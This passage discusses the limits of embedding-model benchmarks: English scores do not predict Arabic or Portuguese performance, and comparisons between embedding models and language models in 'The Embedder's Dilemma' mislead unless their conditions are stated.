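A high score in English also doesn't show that a model does well in other languages. In the same study, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was the best model on English similarity with 88.5, but scored 38.0 on the one Arabic set, where people scored 67.5. Even a multilingual test may not show how well a model does in a particular language. Stekel compared the ranking of 55 models on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard with their ranking on native Portuguese tasks and found a correlation of .75. One model ranked third on the multilingual leaderboard and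 49th on the Portuguese tasks.

Researchers can make a broad comparison less misleading by stating its conditions. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, the best embedding model beat the best language model on classification by 5.6 points, but the embedding models could use thousands of labelled examples, while the language models got only instructions and the names of the categories. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee say they are comparing ways of using the models as people would deploy them, and they expect further training to narrow the gap. A reader who saw only the two averages could easily conclude that language models are worse at understanding what a text is about.
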